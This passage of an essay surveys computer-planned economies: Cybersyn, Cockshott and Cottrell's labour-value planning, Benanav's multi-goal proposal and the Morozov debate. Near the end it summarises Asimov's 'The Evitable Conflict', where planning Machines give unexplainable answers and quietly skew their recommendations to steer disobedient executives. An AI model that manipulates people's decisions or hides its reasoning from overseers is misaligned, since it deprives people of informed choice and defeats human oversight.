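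He preferred this to opinion polls because whoever writes a poll chooses the questions. People may also lie to a pollster if they fear punishment for their answers. With a dial, they could object to something nobody had asked about, and they wouldn't have to explain themselves.

Beer's son built ten prototype meters, and the team tested them at a lecture to about 15 friends from the project. The audience soon learned to rig the system by agreeing to swing between approval and disapproval to throw the lecturer off. A political party could presumably have done the same on a larger scale. The meter also didn't show ministers what people were unhappy about, and Beer worried about policies whose effects take a long time to appear. Viewers might turn their dials down for a painful but necessary policy and up for a pleasant but mistaken one. The team prepared a factory trial, but the government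 fell before it took place.

### Fears of surveillance

The British public first heard of the project in January 1973, when the *Observer* ran an article headlined "Chile run by computer". Beer thought the headline set the tone for everything that followed. He urged the government to respond by showing the operations room on television. Others objected that the room would then need twenty armed guards against sabotage, and the government said nothing. In a lecture that February, Beer told a British audience that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power".

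The headline greatly exaggerated what Cybersyn could do, but the worry had some basis. Beer wanted every plant to report absenteeism, among other measures, as a rough indicator of "social unease". A workers' committee could use this to find out that people were unhappy, but so could a ministry trying to predict where the next strike was likely. Beer also let factories add measures without saying what they stood for, which would have given them some privacy.

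Thomas examined the charge that Beer's model is hostile to freedom and concluded that the Chilean leaders who used it were not hostile to freedom. This helps to defend Allende's government, but a later government could have had other aims. Beer saw this himself, and in April 1973 he warned colleagues that if officials took over some of the tools and dropped the rest of the design, the tools could become "instruments of oppression". That July, the political opposition, which expected to take power soon, sent him messages praising Cybersyn as the best project of Allende's presidency and proposing to continue it without the worker participation.

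### What the coup ended

On 8 September 1973 Allende ordered the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Shalizi thinks, based on Medina's account, that Allende mainly wanted to be closer to the hub of the telex network. The team had finished the drawings for the move by 11 September, when the armed forces overthrew the government. Allende died that day, and the project ended with his presidency.

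The coup prevented the team from finishing Cyberstride's calibration and ended Beer's plans to train workers' committees and test the meters in a factory. With another year or two, the engineers could probably have set up the missing series and shortened some delays. They might also have won over some of the managers who saw no point in sending figures.

Other parts had failed or stalled well before then. Work on CHECO had practically stopped after the October strike. Engineers were still doing the modelling that Beer wanted workers to do, and the staff had stopped giving factories time to fix their own problems, even though the army hadn't pressured them to. Flores had come to doubt that any such system could deal with Chile's larger troubles. As Medina points out, even a finished Cybersyn couldn't have stopped runaway inflation, raised the price of copper or brought back foreign credit.

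In the April 1973 paper, Beer thought the team had met its technical objectives and might yet get managers to use the results. But he called the benefit to ordinary people ambiguous and considered the attempt to create a new system of government a failure. Officials were adopting the parts that suited them, such as Cyberstride and the operations room, without changing their own organization.

Shalizi thinks a completed Cybersyn would have been an early version of a management dashboard, a display that tracks key figures and highlights sudden changes. Its effect on who held power in Chile would have depended on who could see the figures and who had the authority to act on them.

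## Cockshott and Cottrell's computer-planned socialism

Cybersyn could warn that a cement works was falling behind, but it never calculated how much cement the country needed. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell wanted computers to make that calculation for every product. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), they argued that the Soviet Union really had been socialist, that its failure held lessons for socialists, and that a democratic country could plan far better than the Soviet Union had. In their view, the necessary computers and telecommunications became available only around the mid-1980s, and only in the West. By then, leading Soviet economists had lost faith in planning.

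### Paying people in hours

Under the scheme, workers receive one labour token for each hour they work, in principle whatever the job. The tokens are credits on a card, and shops cancel them at the till. People can spend them only on consumer goods and can't transfer them to anyone else, so nobody can use them to buy a factory or hire staff. A flat tax, the same number of tokens for every worker, pays for most public services and new investment. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that a 40-hour week in Britain in 1987 would have paid the equivalent of £300 before tax, about twice what the median woman earned.

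They also wanted planners to do their accounting in hours of labour, because low wages can make a method that wastes labour cheaper. In one of their examples, a contractor has two ways to dig a ditch in a road. Drills and shovels take 100 hours of work on site, plus equipment and fuel that took 100 hours to produce. A mechanical excavator takes 50 hours on site and 125 hours' worth of equipment and fuel, so it saves 25 hours. But the contractor pays labourers £3 an hour, while equipment and fuel cost £7.53 for every hour that went into producing them. The drills and shovels therefore cost £1,053 and the excavator £1,091.25, so the contractor chooses the drills and shovels.

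Katsenelinboigen objected that labour accounting offers no sound way to compare an engineer's hour with a porter's. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest counting the hours spent on training. They estimate that a degree takes about 7,600 hours of study and teaching. Planners would spread these over 15 years of work, and so count each hour a graduate works as about 1.33 hours. Graduates wouldn't need higher pay to make up for the years of study, because students would receive a wage.

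### Bread and oil

To show how the planning would work, Cockshott and Cottrell imagine a country that makes only bread and oil. Each week, 2,000 workers use 2,000 barrels of oil to bake 40,000 loaves, and another 1,000 workers use 500 barrels to produce 3,000. Each unit of output therefore requires:

| | Oil | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| One loaf | 0.05 barrels | 0.05 weeks |
| One barrel of oil | 1/6 of a barrel | 1/3 of a week |

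Soviet planners often began with targets for total output, such as tons of steel. Cockshott and Cottrell begin with what consumers are to receive, here 40,000 loaves and 500 barrels, and work backwards using the standard input-output equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *d* is the list of goods for consumers, *A* is the table of inputs needed per unit, and *x* is the total output of each product. *Ax* is the part of that output that industry itself uses up. No industry uses bread, so the bakeries simply make 40,000 loaves. For oil, the equation is:

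oil = (0.05 × 40,000) + (1/6 × oil) + 500

The answer is 3,000 barrels. Planners who forgot that oil wells also use oil would have ordered only 2,500.

The same table gives each product's labour value, which is all the work that goes into it, including the work that went into its inputs:

barrel = 1/3 + (1/6 × barrel) = 0.4 weeks

loaf = 0.05 + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.07 weeks

With a 40-hour week, a barrel of oil takes 16 hours of labour and a loaf of bread takes 2.8. Multiplying the quantity of each consumer good by its labour value gives 2,800 weeks of labour for the bread and 200 for the oil, which together account for all 3,000 workers. One more barrel for consumers therefore means nearly six fewer loaves.

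### What shop prices tell the planners

At first, the shops charge 2.8 tokens for a loaf of bread and 16 for a barrel of oil. If bread runs out and oil sits unsold, they raise the price of bread and lower the price of oil until both sell. Suppose both sell at 2.85 tokens a loaf and 12 a barrel, and that people spend everything they earn. The country is then putting 16 hours of work into each barrel, but people will give only 12 hours of their own work for it.

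The planners order more of a good that sells above its labour value and less of one that sells below it. For example, they might order 41,000 loaves and 325 barrels of oil for the next period. Solving the equation again gives a total of 2,850 barrels, so 50 workers move from the oil industry to the bakeries. The planners repeat this until prices are close to labour values. They never quite finish, because tastes change and a good's labour value can change when factories make more of it.

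Unlike in Lange's 1936 scheme, only consumer goods have prices that respond to supply and demand. The plan assigns steel to factories, and no factory can buy more.

Mises's objection that labour accounting can hide the use of a scarce material still applies to the labour values. Cockshott and Cottrell handle scarce natural resources separately, as limits that the plan must not exceed. These limits would stop planners from using copper the country doesn't have, but an engineer comparing two designs by their labour values wouldn't see which one wasted copper.

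### Half an hour or a thousand years

A real economy has millions of products instead of two. Cockshott and Cottrell calculated that solving the equations for a million products by the textbook method would keep a supercomputer of the 1980s busy for 50 billion seconds, or about 1,600 years. (The book says 16,000 years, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

Cockshott and Cottrell get around this with the shortcut that would also have helped OGAS. The computer corrects a guess in rounds and skips the inputs that a product doesn't use. A full table for 10 million products has 100 trillion cells, but most are empty because, for example, sausage factories don't use toothpaste. If the average product has 200 direct inputs, only 2 billion cells contain anything, and the computer stores just those. In the bread-and-oil country, its successive estimates for oil would be 2,500, 2,917, 2,986 and 2,998,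 approaching 3,000. For 10 million products, Cockshott and Cottrell allowed 100 rounds, with ten computer instructions for each stored cell in each round. This comes to 2 trillion instructions, which would take a little over half an hour at a billion a second.

Shalizi, the critic of Cybersyn, arrived at a thousand years instead. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) is an essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet dream of an optimal plan. It asks how long a computer would need to find the best plan by linear programming, the kind of mathematics that Kantorovich had pioneered. According to Shalizi, the best guarantee then available was a number of steps proportional to:

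(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

Here *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints, and *ε* is the error the planners will accept. If *m* and *n* both grow a thousandfold, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the error enters the formula only as a logarithm.

Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could handle 12 million quantities, one for each Soviet product, in a second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities, and because computing time grows faster than the number of quantities, the calculation would take roughly a thousand years.

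In P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms*, Cockshott replies that such objections assume "pathologically inefficient" methods. That is a little unfair, since Shalizi used the best general method. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Cockshott and Cottrell's half hour is the time needed to work out what industry must produce to deliver a given list of goods, when there is one known way to make each. Shalizi's thousand years is the time needed to find the best possible plan. The bakers and oil workers had no choice of method. If there were a second kind of oven that used less labour and more oil, and only a limited number of each kind, the equation *x* = *Ax* + *d* wouldn't determine how many loaves to bake in each.

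The sparse method could probably handle Shalizi's thousand locations. Twelve billion products would take 1,200 times as long as 10 million, assuming they still had about 200 inputs each. That would be four weeks on the machine Cockshott and Cottrell had in mind, or 40 minutes on one a thousand times faster. So they seem to be right that a computer can balance a very detailed plan.

Finding the best plan is harder, but Shalizi's figure is an upper limit for one family of methods and doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Shalizi acknowledges this and considers whether the economy might have some structure that makes the task easier, mainly by examining whether the problem splits into separate parts. Shalizi concludes that it doesn't, because every industry needs labour. But an economy connected in this way can still have a mostly empty table, which a planner might be able to use.

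When machines and stocks are limited, Cockshott and Cottrell settle for a good plan instead of the best one. They give each industry a "harmony" score, which depends on how far its output is above or below target. The computer then shifts resources in the plan from industries with high scores to those with low ones until the scores are about equal. On an ordinary workstation, this took about 300 seconds for 4,000 industries. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott puts the running time at *N* log *N* for an economy of complexity *N*, so doubling the complexity slightly more than doubles the time. He later tried a standard linear programming package and agreed that it was too slow for very detailed plans.

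The harmony method can get stuck short of the best plan. Early versions often left resources unused, so Cockshott and Cottrell had to add a temporary bias towards higher output. They give no guarantee of how close the final plan comes to the best one.

Shalizi also points out that a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a certain minimum however few passengers it carries. A table of fixed inputs per unit can't represent this, and no general method can find the best plan quickly when such costs are common. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, partly addresses the problem by having each factory report how its needs change with its output. A computer would then recalculate the plan every night. In simulations, ordinary hardware could plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones. But the method is sure to find the best plan only if the planning problem is convex,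 a mathematical property it loses when there are fixed costs like those of the flight.

Markets don't find the best plan in these cases either, as Shalizi acknowledges. Fixed costs tend to produce monopolies, and the theorems on market efficiency no longer apply. A socialist planner could reasonably settle for a merely good plan, if people can agree on what makes one plan better than another.

### Choosing the objective

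Shalizi doubts that they can, and this seems a more serious objection than the thousand years. Somebody has to decide how many diapers a towel is worth. Kantorovich fixed the proportions of goods in advance, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Voters can't compare plans with millions of entries. If they vote on summaries, officials must fill in the details, and each detail involves another judgement about what matters. Shalizi therefore thinks no neutral technical procedure can supply the objective.

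The harmony score is a good example of how hard it is to write one down. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted shortages to count for more than surpluses, because people mind missing something more than they enjoy having extra. Let *u* be the gap between output and target, as a share of the target. Their illustrative formula is:

harmony = −*u*² if output is below target

harmony = √*u* if output is on or above target

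With this formula, a 10 percent shortage subtracts 0.01 points and a 10 percent surplus adds about 0.32. A computer that maximized the total would leave people short of bread to give them extra oil, the opposite of what the authors intended. Their procedure limits the damage by evening out the scores across industries.

Cottrell and Cockshott have also questioned whether an optimizer needs a single score. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies*, a critical article, quotes their example of a butterfly, whose neural network finds nectar efficiently without reducing everything to one number. But their own planning program uses a single score, the average harmony of the economy.

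Cockshott and Cottrell have a better answer for consumer goods, because shoppers choose those. Shalizi thinks any plan needs feedback from what sells and what doesn't, and that markets go wrong largely because rich people's whims count for more than poor people's needs. Shops where everyone has a similar number of tokens come close to what Shalizi asks for. But sales in those shops can't determine how much to spend on hospitals, or how much of today's output to give up for new factories.

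Cockshott and Cottrell would put these broad decisions to a popular vote. A ballot would list the main public services by the hours each worker contributes to them, such as three hours a week for health and four for education. People could vote to raise or lower each one by up to a fixed percentage. If the limit is 5 percent and 60 percent of voters want more spent on health, the majority is 20 points, so the budget rises by 20 percent of the limit, or 1 percent. The tax would adjust automatically, so nobody could vote for more services and lower taxes. People would also vote on the share of national income to invest.

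Below this level, teams of professional economists would draw up alternative plans, and a jury of citizens would choose between them. Citizens chosen by lot would also supervise the planning agency, the broadcasters, the health service and individual industries, sometimes alongside people who work there. There would be no government ministers or head of state. Cockshott and Cottrell follow Aristotle in thinking that elections favour the wealthy and well educated, and that a large enough random sample represents the public better. Each committee would run its own area but couldn't disregard a popular vote, such as one to phase out nuclear power.

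This gives ordinary people much more power to correct the planners than OGAS or Cybersyn ever did. Choosing people by lot also makes it harder for a permanent group of officials to take over and for enterprises to know in advance whom to befriend. But the jury can only choose among the plans the economists offer, and it may not notice an assumption that all the plans share. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that a shop assistant can judge whether a decision is in her interest as well as a member of parliament can. This is a good argument for letting her choose between health care and new roads, but a weaker one for relying on her to find a mistake in a plan with 10 million products.

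### Boettke and Candela's objection

Cockshott and Cottrell think most of the data for such a plan already exist. A company's purchase orders show what it uses, and many firms plan production with spreadsheets. Each workplace could calculate the labour value of its own product and report any change to a central computer. That computer would broadcast the new values by teletext, which sent pages of text along with television signals, and every workplace would update its figures. A million labour values could go out every 20 minutes. Firms would have to give up commercial secrecy, and every product would need a standard code.

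Boettke and Candela, who follow Mises and Hayek, object in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that better computing can't replace discovery through market competition. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, they ask only whether the proposed means could achieve socialists' own ends.

If they are right, the spreadsheets will soon be out of date, and updating them faster won't fix this. The spreadsheets record methods that firms found while competing for customers and bidding against each other for materials. A planned economy could copy the spreadsheets on its first day, but it would have abolished much of the process that produced them.

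Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in computing have important implications for whether planning is feasible, and that the debate has already changed in response to them. Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme also allows some discovery. Shoppers still reveal what they want by buying it, and engineers can register a new production method with the planning computers, which then determine how much to use it.

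The scheme is weaker when somebody has a promising idea but no good figures. An engineer might suspect, for example, that a new oven would halve the bakeries' use of oil. In a market economy, ten investors may turn her down before an eleventh lends her the money. Under the plan, one system judges the idea, using estimates that nobody can check until somebody builds the oven. A planning agency could set aside resources for risky projects, but it would have to resist spending them on safer ones. Boettke and Candela's argument therefore seems stronger as a warning about innovation than as proof that planners couldn't run existing industries.

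### New products and bad ball bearings

Some supporters of planning share this worry. In *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, Samothrakis (2024) points out that *x* = *Ax* + *d* contains only products that already exist. Planners who filled in the table in 2023 and worked from it until 2030 could perfect the 2023 economy, but they would add no new products. They could keep up only by copying new products from capitalist countries.

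Samothrakis makes the point by comparing planning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. An equation of the same form as *x* = *Ax* + *d* gives the reward the program can expect if it keeps its present strategy, but the program has to search for a better strategy. Similarly, the planners' equation gives what is needed to deliver a list of known goods but doesn't identify new ones to add.

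Supporters of planning usually reply that innovation can come from somewhere else. Samothrakis reads Cockshott and Cottrell as treating innovation as largely cultural and outside the planning system. The economist Robin Hahnel expects workers' councils to innovate because better products would help them get their proposals approved. Samothrakis regards such answers as afterthoughts. The criticism applies less to new ways of making bread, which engineers can register, than to entirely new products, since shoppers can't bid up the price of something that doesn't exist.

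Even a product that exists elsewhere may arrive too late. Samothrakis quotes a story from the British film-maker Adam Curtis, who found an interview with a woman who had worked at Gosplan. In the story, Gosplan's computers predicted that people would want stacked heels, but the heels had gone out of fashion by the time the planners had told the factories how to make them.

Factories can also game their orders, like the bakery paid by the loaf. Samothrakis, who uses the example of an order for 100 loaves, calls this an instance of Goodhart's law and expects planners to respond with ever more detailed instructions, which would lead to cleverer cheating and more bureaucracy.

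Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme guards fairly well against bad bread and exaggerated input needs. Shoppers won't pay full price for a bad loaf, so its price falls below its labour value and the planners order fewer. A bakery that exaggerates the flour and labour it needs raises its bread's labour value, which also lowers the ratio of price to labour value. Workers get no bonus for a good ratio, so they have less to gain from cheating than a Soviet director had. But they still have some reason to cheat, because a bakery with a poor ratio shrinks, and its staff have a right to a job but not to their present one.

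Ball bearings are a harder case because they have no shop price. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest looking at all the consumer goods made with a particular part. If these sell for less than their labour values on average, by more than chance would explain, the planners should investigate the part. Suppose the gap between price and labour value typically varies by about 10 percent from one good to another, and a certain bearing goes into 25 goods. The test would then flag the bearing only if those goods sold, on average, for more than about 4 percent below their labour values. If slightly rough bearings lowered the price of every good by 2 percent, the planners would probably never notice.

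The bicycle factory would notice the bad bearings, but it can't switch suppliers. It can only complain to the planners, and meanwhile its own score suffers because of them. Cockshott and Cottrell want at least two producers of most goods so that planners can compare the labour values of their products. This comparison would expose a supplier that wastes labour, but one that makes bad bearings might look efficient because they take less time to make.

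Samothrakis would have planners do less. Since they can't know what people will want, they should concentrate on things with many uses, such as tools, processed materials and instruction videos. A ready meal has only one use, while water is useful whatever people decide to make. The idea comes from AI research, where one definition of an agent's power is how well it could do on average across many possible goals. Users would judge the quality of the goods. Staff would work at the planning institution for at most five to seven years, alongside many citizens chosen by lot, so that nobody could make a career of controlling it.

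The institution would also deliver basic necessities such as food and shoes, and would operate alongside the market. This avoids many of the problems of planning every product, but it transfers some of the work to households. Samothrakis would rather supply raw coffee beans and roasters than ground coffee, and prefers home or communal mills to large bakeries. Planners who counted only paid hours would record this as a saving of labour, even if people spent unpaid hours grinding flour.

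## Benanav's economy of many goals and Morozov's objection

Cockshott and Cottrell's planning program still rated each plan by one number, the average harmony of its industries. Aaron Benanav (2025), of Cornell University, proposes an economy without such a number. *New Left Review* published the proposal in two parts, *Beyond Capitalism I* (May–June 2025) and *Beyond Capitalism II* (July–August 2025). Both also appeared in Spanish, as *Más allá del capitalismo—1* and *Más allá del capitalismo—2*.

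Benanav faults both capitalism and Soviet planning for pursuing a single goal, profit in one case and output in the other, and neglecting most of the other things people care about. He credits the pursuit of profit with a twentyfold rise in average real incomes in the richest countries since the 1820s, but thinks it is badly suited to problems such as climate change and caring for ageing populations. He argues that adding other goals while profit remains the main one doesn't help much, because companies turn those goals into numerical targets and then comply mostly on paper.

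The proposal draws most on Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who first worked on these questions around the time of the Bavarian Soviet Republic of 1919. Neurath argued that good housing, decent work and a healthy environment can't substitute for one another, so no single unit can measure them all. He thought planners should describe each result in its own terms. For a coal mine, they might list the tons of coal it produces, the number of miners who fall ill and the years until the coal runs out.

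Mises thought planners couldn't choose rationally without a common unit. Neurath thought they didn't need one, because people can compare a few complete plans and pick one, much as a family chooses a home without converting the garden and the commute into the same unit. Neurath also developed pictorial statistics, and Benanav wants similar pictures to help people compare plans.

### Two currencies and a public ledger

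In Benanav's economy, people buy consumer goods with "credits", which they receive as a basic income and as wages. Firms use "points" to pay for materials, premises and labour. Nobody can exchange credits for points, and unused points expire, so a firm can't build up profits. Firms still choose their suppliers and set their prices. A clothing firm receives new points according to its share of consumer spending, and a clinic according to the population it serves. Workers run the firms, but professional bodies called Technical Associations pay their wages, so a firm can't raise its workers' pay by selling more.

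The Soviet Union had a similar arrangement, with cash rubles for households and a separate kind of ruble for transactions between enterprises. According to Benanav, the barrier between them broke down during the reforms of the late 1980s. He expects software to enforce it better. Software can block the conversion of points into credits, but managers could still trade favours.

A public digital ledger called the Data Matrix records every transaction, with personal purchases made anonymous. It also separately tracks energy use, pollution, working conditions and well-being, among other measures. Machine-learning programs use the data to make forecasts. A neighbourhood group could use an interface like ChatGPT's to ask what would happen if the city built denser public housing.

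The Data Matrix gives advice rather than calculating a plan. It might show a firm that one supplier has too many orders and suggest another, but the firm can ignore the suggestion. Anyone may use it, whereas Glushkov's design for OGAS limited access to authorized users. People can also challenge what it measures. For example, an association of carers could reject time-and-motion studies and ask for interviews that give a better picture of their work.

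Voters decide how to divide the points between broad areas such as public services, consumer goods and investment. Firms can't pay for their own expansion, so they apply to their sector's elected Investment Board. In a 2025 talk, *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav suggested about twenty boards, with members representing workers, users and the wider community. Board staff check the estimated costs, members hear evidence, and the board votes. Firms in good standing automatically get money for maintenance and small upgrades.

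Temporary committees handle changes that involve many sectors, such as phasing out fossil fuels. Each committee draws up competing plans, and voters choose one in a referendum. The committee then pays for projects that fit the plan and that the boards approve.

Much of this follows the economist Pat Devine, who wanted such boards to negotiate until they agreed. Benanav expects people to keep disagreeing, so he would have the boards vote.

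### Choosing between housing plans

One of Benanav's examples is a choice between building new public housing to a high standard and refitting old buildings, which is better for the environment but less comfortable to live in. Suppose a housing board can afford one of four equally expensive plans. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Homes | Floor space per home | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
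| New houses | 400 | 80 m² | 24,000 tons |
| Refitted buildings | 500 | 55 m² | 7,500 tons |
| Prefabricated flats | 650 | 50 m² | 26,000 tons |
| Converted offices | 450 | 50 m² | 9,000 tons |

The board can reject the converted offices because refitting old buildings provides more and larger homes and emits less carbon. It can't choose among the other three plans from the figures alone, because the new houses have the most space, refitting emits the least carbon, and the prefabricated flats house the most people.

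A planner with an objective function would settle the matter with weights. For example:

score = homes + *a* × floor space − *b* × thousands of tons of carbon

| Weight on space (*a*) | Weight on carbon (*b*) | New houses | Refitted buildings | Prefabricated flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 960 | **975** | 890 |
| 10 | 5 | **1,080** | 1,013 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 5 | 680 | 738 | **770** |

As in the earlier example of tractors and refrigerators, the weights decide which plan wins. Benanav would have the board vote on the plans directly. Members could then argue about homes and tons of carbon instead of the values of *a* and *b*. They also wouldn't have to agree on their reasons. One member might support refitting to help the climate and another to preserve a familiar street.

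The vote still implies a weighting of the goals. If the board chooses refitting over new houses, it has decided that 100 extra homes and 16,500 fewer tons of carbon are worth giving up 25 square metres per home. Other boards may weigh the goals differently. Suppose the housing board spends 1,000 points for each ton of carbon it avoids, while the transport board rejects a project that would avoid a ton for 100 points. A million points would avoid 1,000 tons in housing and 10,000 in transport. Unless the housing project has other benefits that justify the difference, the country is wasting points, and a common shadow price for carbon would have made this obvious.

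The voting rules can also do the work of weights. Imagine that the board has three groups of equal size:

- Builders prefer new houses, then refitting, then prefabricated flats.
- Families on the waiting list prefer prefabricated flats, then new houses, then refitting.
- Neighbours prefer refitting, then prefabricated flats, then new houses.

A majority prefers new houses to refitting, a majority prefers refitting to prefabricated flats, and a majority prefers prefabricated flats to new houses. If the board first votes between new houses and refitting, new houses win and then lose to the flats. If it first votes between refitting and the flats, refitting wins and then loses to new houses. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the plan, and so can whoever decides how many seats each group gets. Benanav leaves the method of election open.

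The choice of criteria also affects which plans the board can rule out. If someone adds distance from the city centre, the converted offices may be the best plan on that criterion, and the board can no longer rule them out. Each new criterion makes it easier to find a reason to keep a bad plan.

### Gaming, failure and delay

Having several goals should make cruder kinds of gaming harder. In Benanav's economy, a committee would review each firm's work as a whole. Its members, chosen by lot, would include customers and workers from similar firms. If the hypothetical pot factory made only pots, they could object even if no target covered pans. This eases the specification problem, because nobody has to put everything that matters into a formula beforehand.

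Some incentives to game the system remain. A firm that makes consumer goods still gets a budget based on its sales, so it has a reason to pursue sales at the expense of other goals. Firms that want investment have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of their proposals, and benefits such as cleaner air or better jobs are harder to check than costs. Because points expire, firms may also rush to spend them at the end of each quarter, whether or not they need anything.

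Failure would be harder to recognize. The committees would ask whether a firm is near the "production frontier", where it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. A bakery falls short if another with the same resources does better on everything. But with five or six goals, most bakeries will be best at something. One that wastes flour can say that it gave priority to a relaxed working day, which may be a sensible choice or just an excuse. Benanav wants firms to be able to explain themselves in this way. Outside administrators take over a firm that keeps failing, but someone first has to reject its explanations. A private bakery that runs out of money usually has to close, however good its reasons are.

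Large decisions would also be slow. A housing project needs a proposal, hearings and a vote. If board members veto it, its supporters have to revise it and wait for another cycle. Board members could also trade votes, supporting each other's weaker projects. Everyday production should be faster, because firms order their own supplies without asking a board.

In the talk, Benanav accepted that the process would be "chaotic and to some extent incoherent" and called this a virtue, because society could keep trying things without first agreeing on them. That seems reasonable for housing, where a city can try several approaches at once, but it's riskier for an electricity grid, whose parts have to fit together. Benanav does propose a separate committee to jointly fund connected projects, such as energy storage and electric transport.

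### Morozov's objection

After both essays appeared, the technology writer Evgeny Morozov criticized them in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. Benanav and Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, each responded in the same magazine. Morozov answered them both in 2026 in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*.

Morozov objects that people don't form their values first and then apply them to technology, because using a technology changes what they want and what they can do. "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life," he writes, and nobody decided beforehand what it would mean for teaching, writing or friendship. People are working this out as they use the bots, and the companies that design them influence the answers. An Investment Board that sets goals for AI is therefore choosing them on behalf of people whom AI is already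 changing. Morozov doesn't think more democratic procedures can solve this. (AI alignment researchers study a related problem, in which an optimizer changes the goals of the people it serves.)

Morozov imagines a board that requires AI systems to be fair, private and energy-efficient. The systems might meet every requirement, yet users might still feel that others had designed the systems for them. He would rather have many publicly supported experiments. A city might run open models trained on local documents, under rules its residents set, while artists and archivists build models for endangered languages. People would discover what they valued by using these systems, which they could change or abandon.

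In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav replied that his framework never required society to fix its values in advance. He wrote, in a passage Morozov quotes, that values are "clarified, contested, and recomposed over time" as people act and see the consequences. He also complained that Morozov listed attractive features of socialism without describing institutions that could sustain them.

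Morozov answered that he had already called Benanav's socialism experimental, and that his complaint was about where new values come from. He argued that in the original essays, new values come mostly from publicly funded cultural and political associations, which Benanav calls the Free Sector. The boards and firms then put these values into practice, and Morozov saw no way for experience in production to change them. He suggested that Benanav had added the more flexible account later.

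The record mostly favours Benanav on this point. The 2025 talk already described people's values as changing through the decisions they make. In the second essay, evaluation committees report unexpected results of investments and propose new questions, and carers can dispute how officials measure their work. Experience in production can therefore affect a society's goals, though perhaps more slowly than AI products change.

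Morozov's objection is stronger when applied to the Data Matrix. Many voters would learn about their options through its chat interface, whose summaries would have to put some information first and leave some out. If the summaries always began with costs, for example, people might come to care more about costs. They could vote to change the interface, but they would be judging it with priorities it had helped to form. Independent summaries from several groups would reduce this danger, which is one argument for having a variety of systems, as Morozov proposes.

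In his rejoinder, Morozov also raises a problem for planning in general. He cites a 1991 article by the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, *The Market as a Creative Process*, who wrote that a market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". In their view, even an all-knowing and benevolent planner couldn't plan for products and ways of living that nobody has thought of yet. This goes further than Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, since an all-knowing planner would already have that knowledge.

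Benanav can partly answer this point, because the boards reserve money for new firms and the Free Sector doesn't have to justify its projects in advance. Still, someone with an odd idea for a factory would have to persuade a board to fund it. Morozov adds that firms will keep putting efficiency first, because they have strict budgets and outsiders take them over if they fail. He may be right, but any economy with limited steel and labour needs some check on waste.

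Morozov's own alternative is much less developed. The city and the archivists would both need computers, electricity and engineers, and he doesn't explain who would decide how much each gets. He calls designing such mechanisms mostly "a fool's errand", because socialists need to offer a way of life that people want before they work out how to run it. He doubts that many people would choose endless meetings about scarce resources over the promise of colonizing Mars.

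Morozov also accused Benanav of saying almost nothing about how to bring about such an economy. In May 2026 Benanav published a third part, *Beyond capitalism: from design to implementation*, which proposes a series of major reforms. Each would shift the balance of power enough to make the next one possible.

### Weatherby's third position

Weatherby agrees with parts of both arguments. In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter in response to the two *New Left Review* essays and Morozov's first article, he accepts Benanav's point that choosing several goals is a political matter. He quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, who says that "you can't optimize a trade-off". He also agrees with Morozov that markets and optimization have produced much of what is new in the modern economy. But AI companies are already running the kind of experiments Morozov wants, and Weatherby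 doesn't expect either policy proposals or experiments to decide what happens.

Weatherby argues instead that capitalism is making its own executives unnecessary. The mathematics of optimization, the economics of rational choice and modern AI developed together, and all treat decisions as a search for the best score. If running a company consists of such decisions, a machine should eventually be able to do it, and the money that now goes to executives could go to workers. He presents this as the direction the technology is heading, but says society probably shouldn't follow it.

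His main example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. The model ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation as marketing and lost money. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive. Results improved, but Anthropic suggested in its report that this may have happened despite the second model.

Morozov replied that chief executives mainly raise money by telling persuasive stories, and that he would believe AI could replace them when one persuaded the rulers of Saudi Arabia to write a billion-dollar cheque. The vending machine's losses are weak evidence either way, since later models may do much better. Even a very capable model wouldn't settle the dispute between Benanav and Morozov, though. Anthropic chose profit as the vending machine's goal, and if a company replaced its chief executive with AI, its shareholders would still choose what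 the AI pursued.

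## Proposals for a fully automated economy

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four computers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy. They obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm a human being. People still have jobs, but famine and mass unemployment have ended. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief official, says that ownership of the means of production has become "obsolescent", because any owner would run a factory as the Machines advised.

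Then small errors appear. The steel industry produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off a few thousand workers. Nobody can check the Machines' reasoning, because mathematicians used one computer to design a more complex one, used that to design the next, and after ten such steps could no longer follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation".

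Byerley suspects sabotage by executives who belong to an anti-Machine group and ignore the Machines' advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that ignoring it makes no difference, because the Machines learn how each executive disobeys and allow for it. For example, to get 100 tons of steel from a director who always makes 10 percent more than recommended, a Machine can recommend 91.

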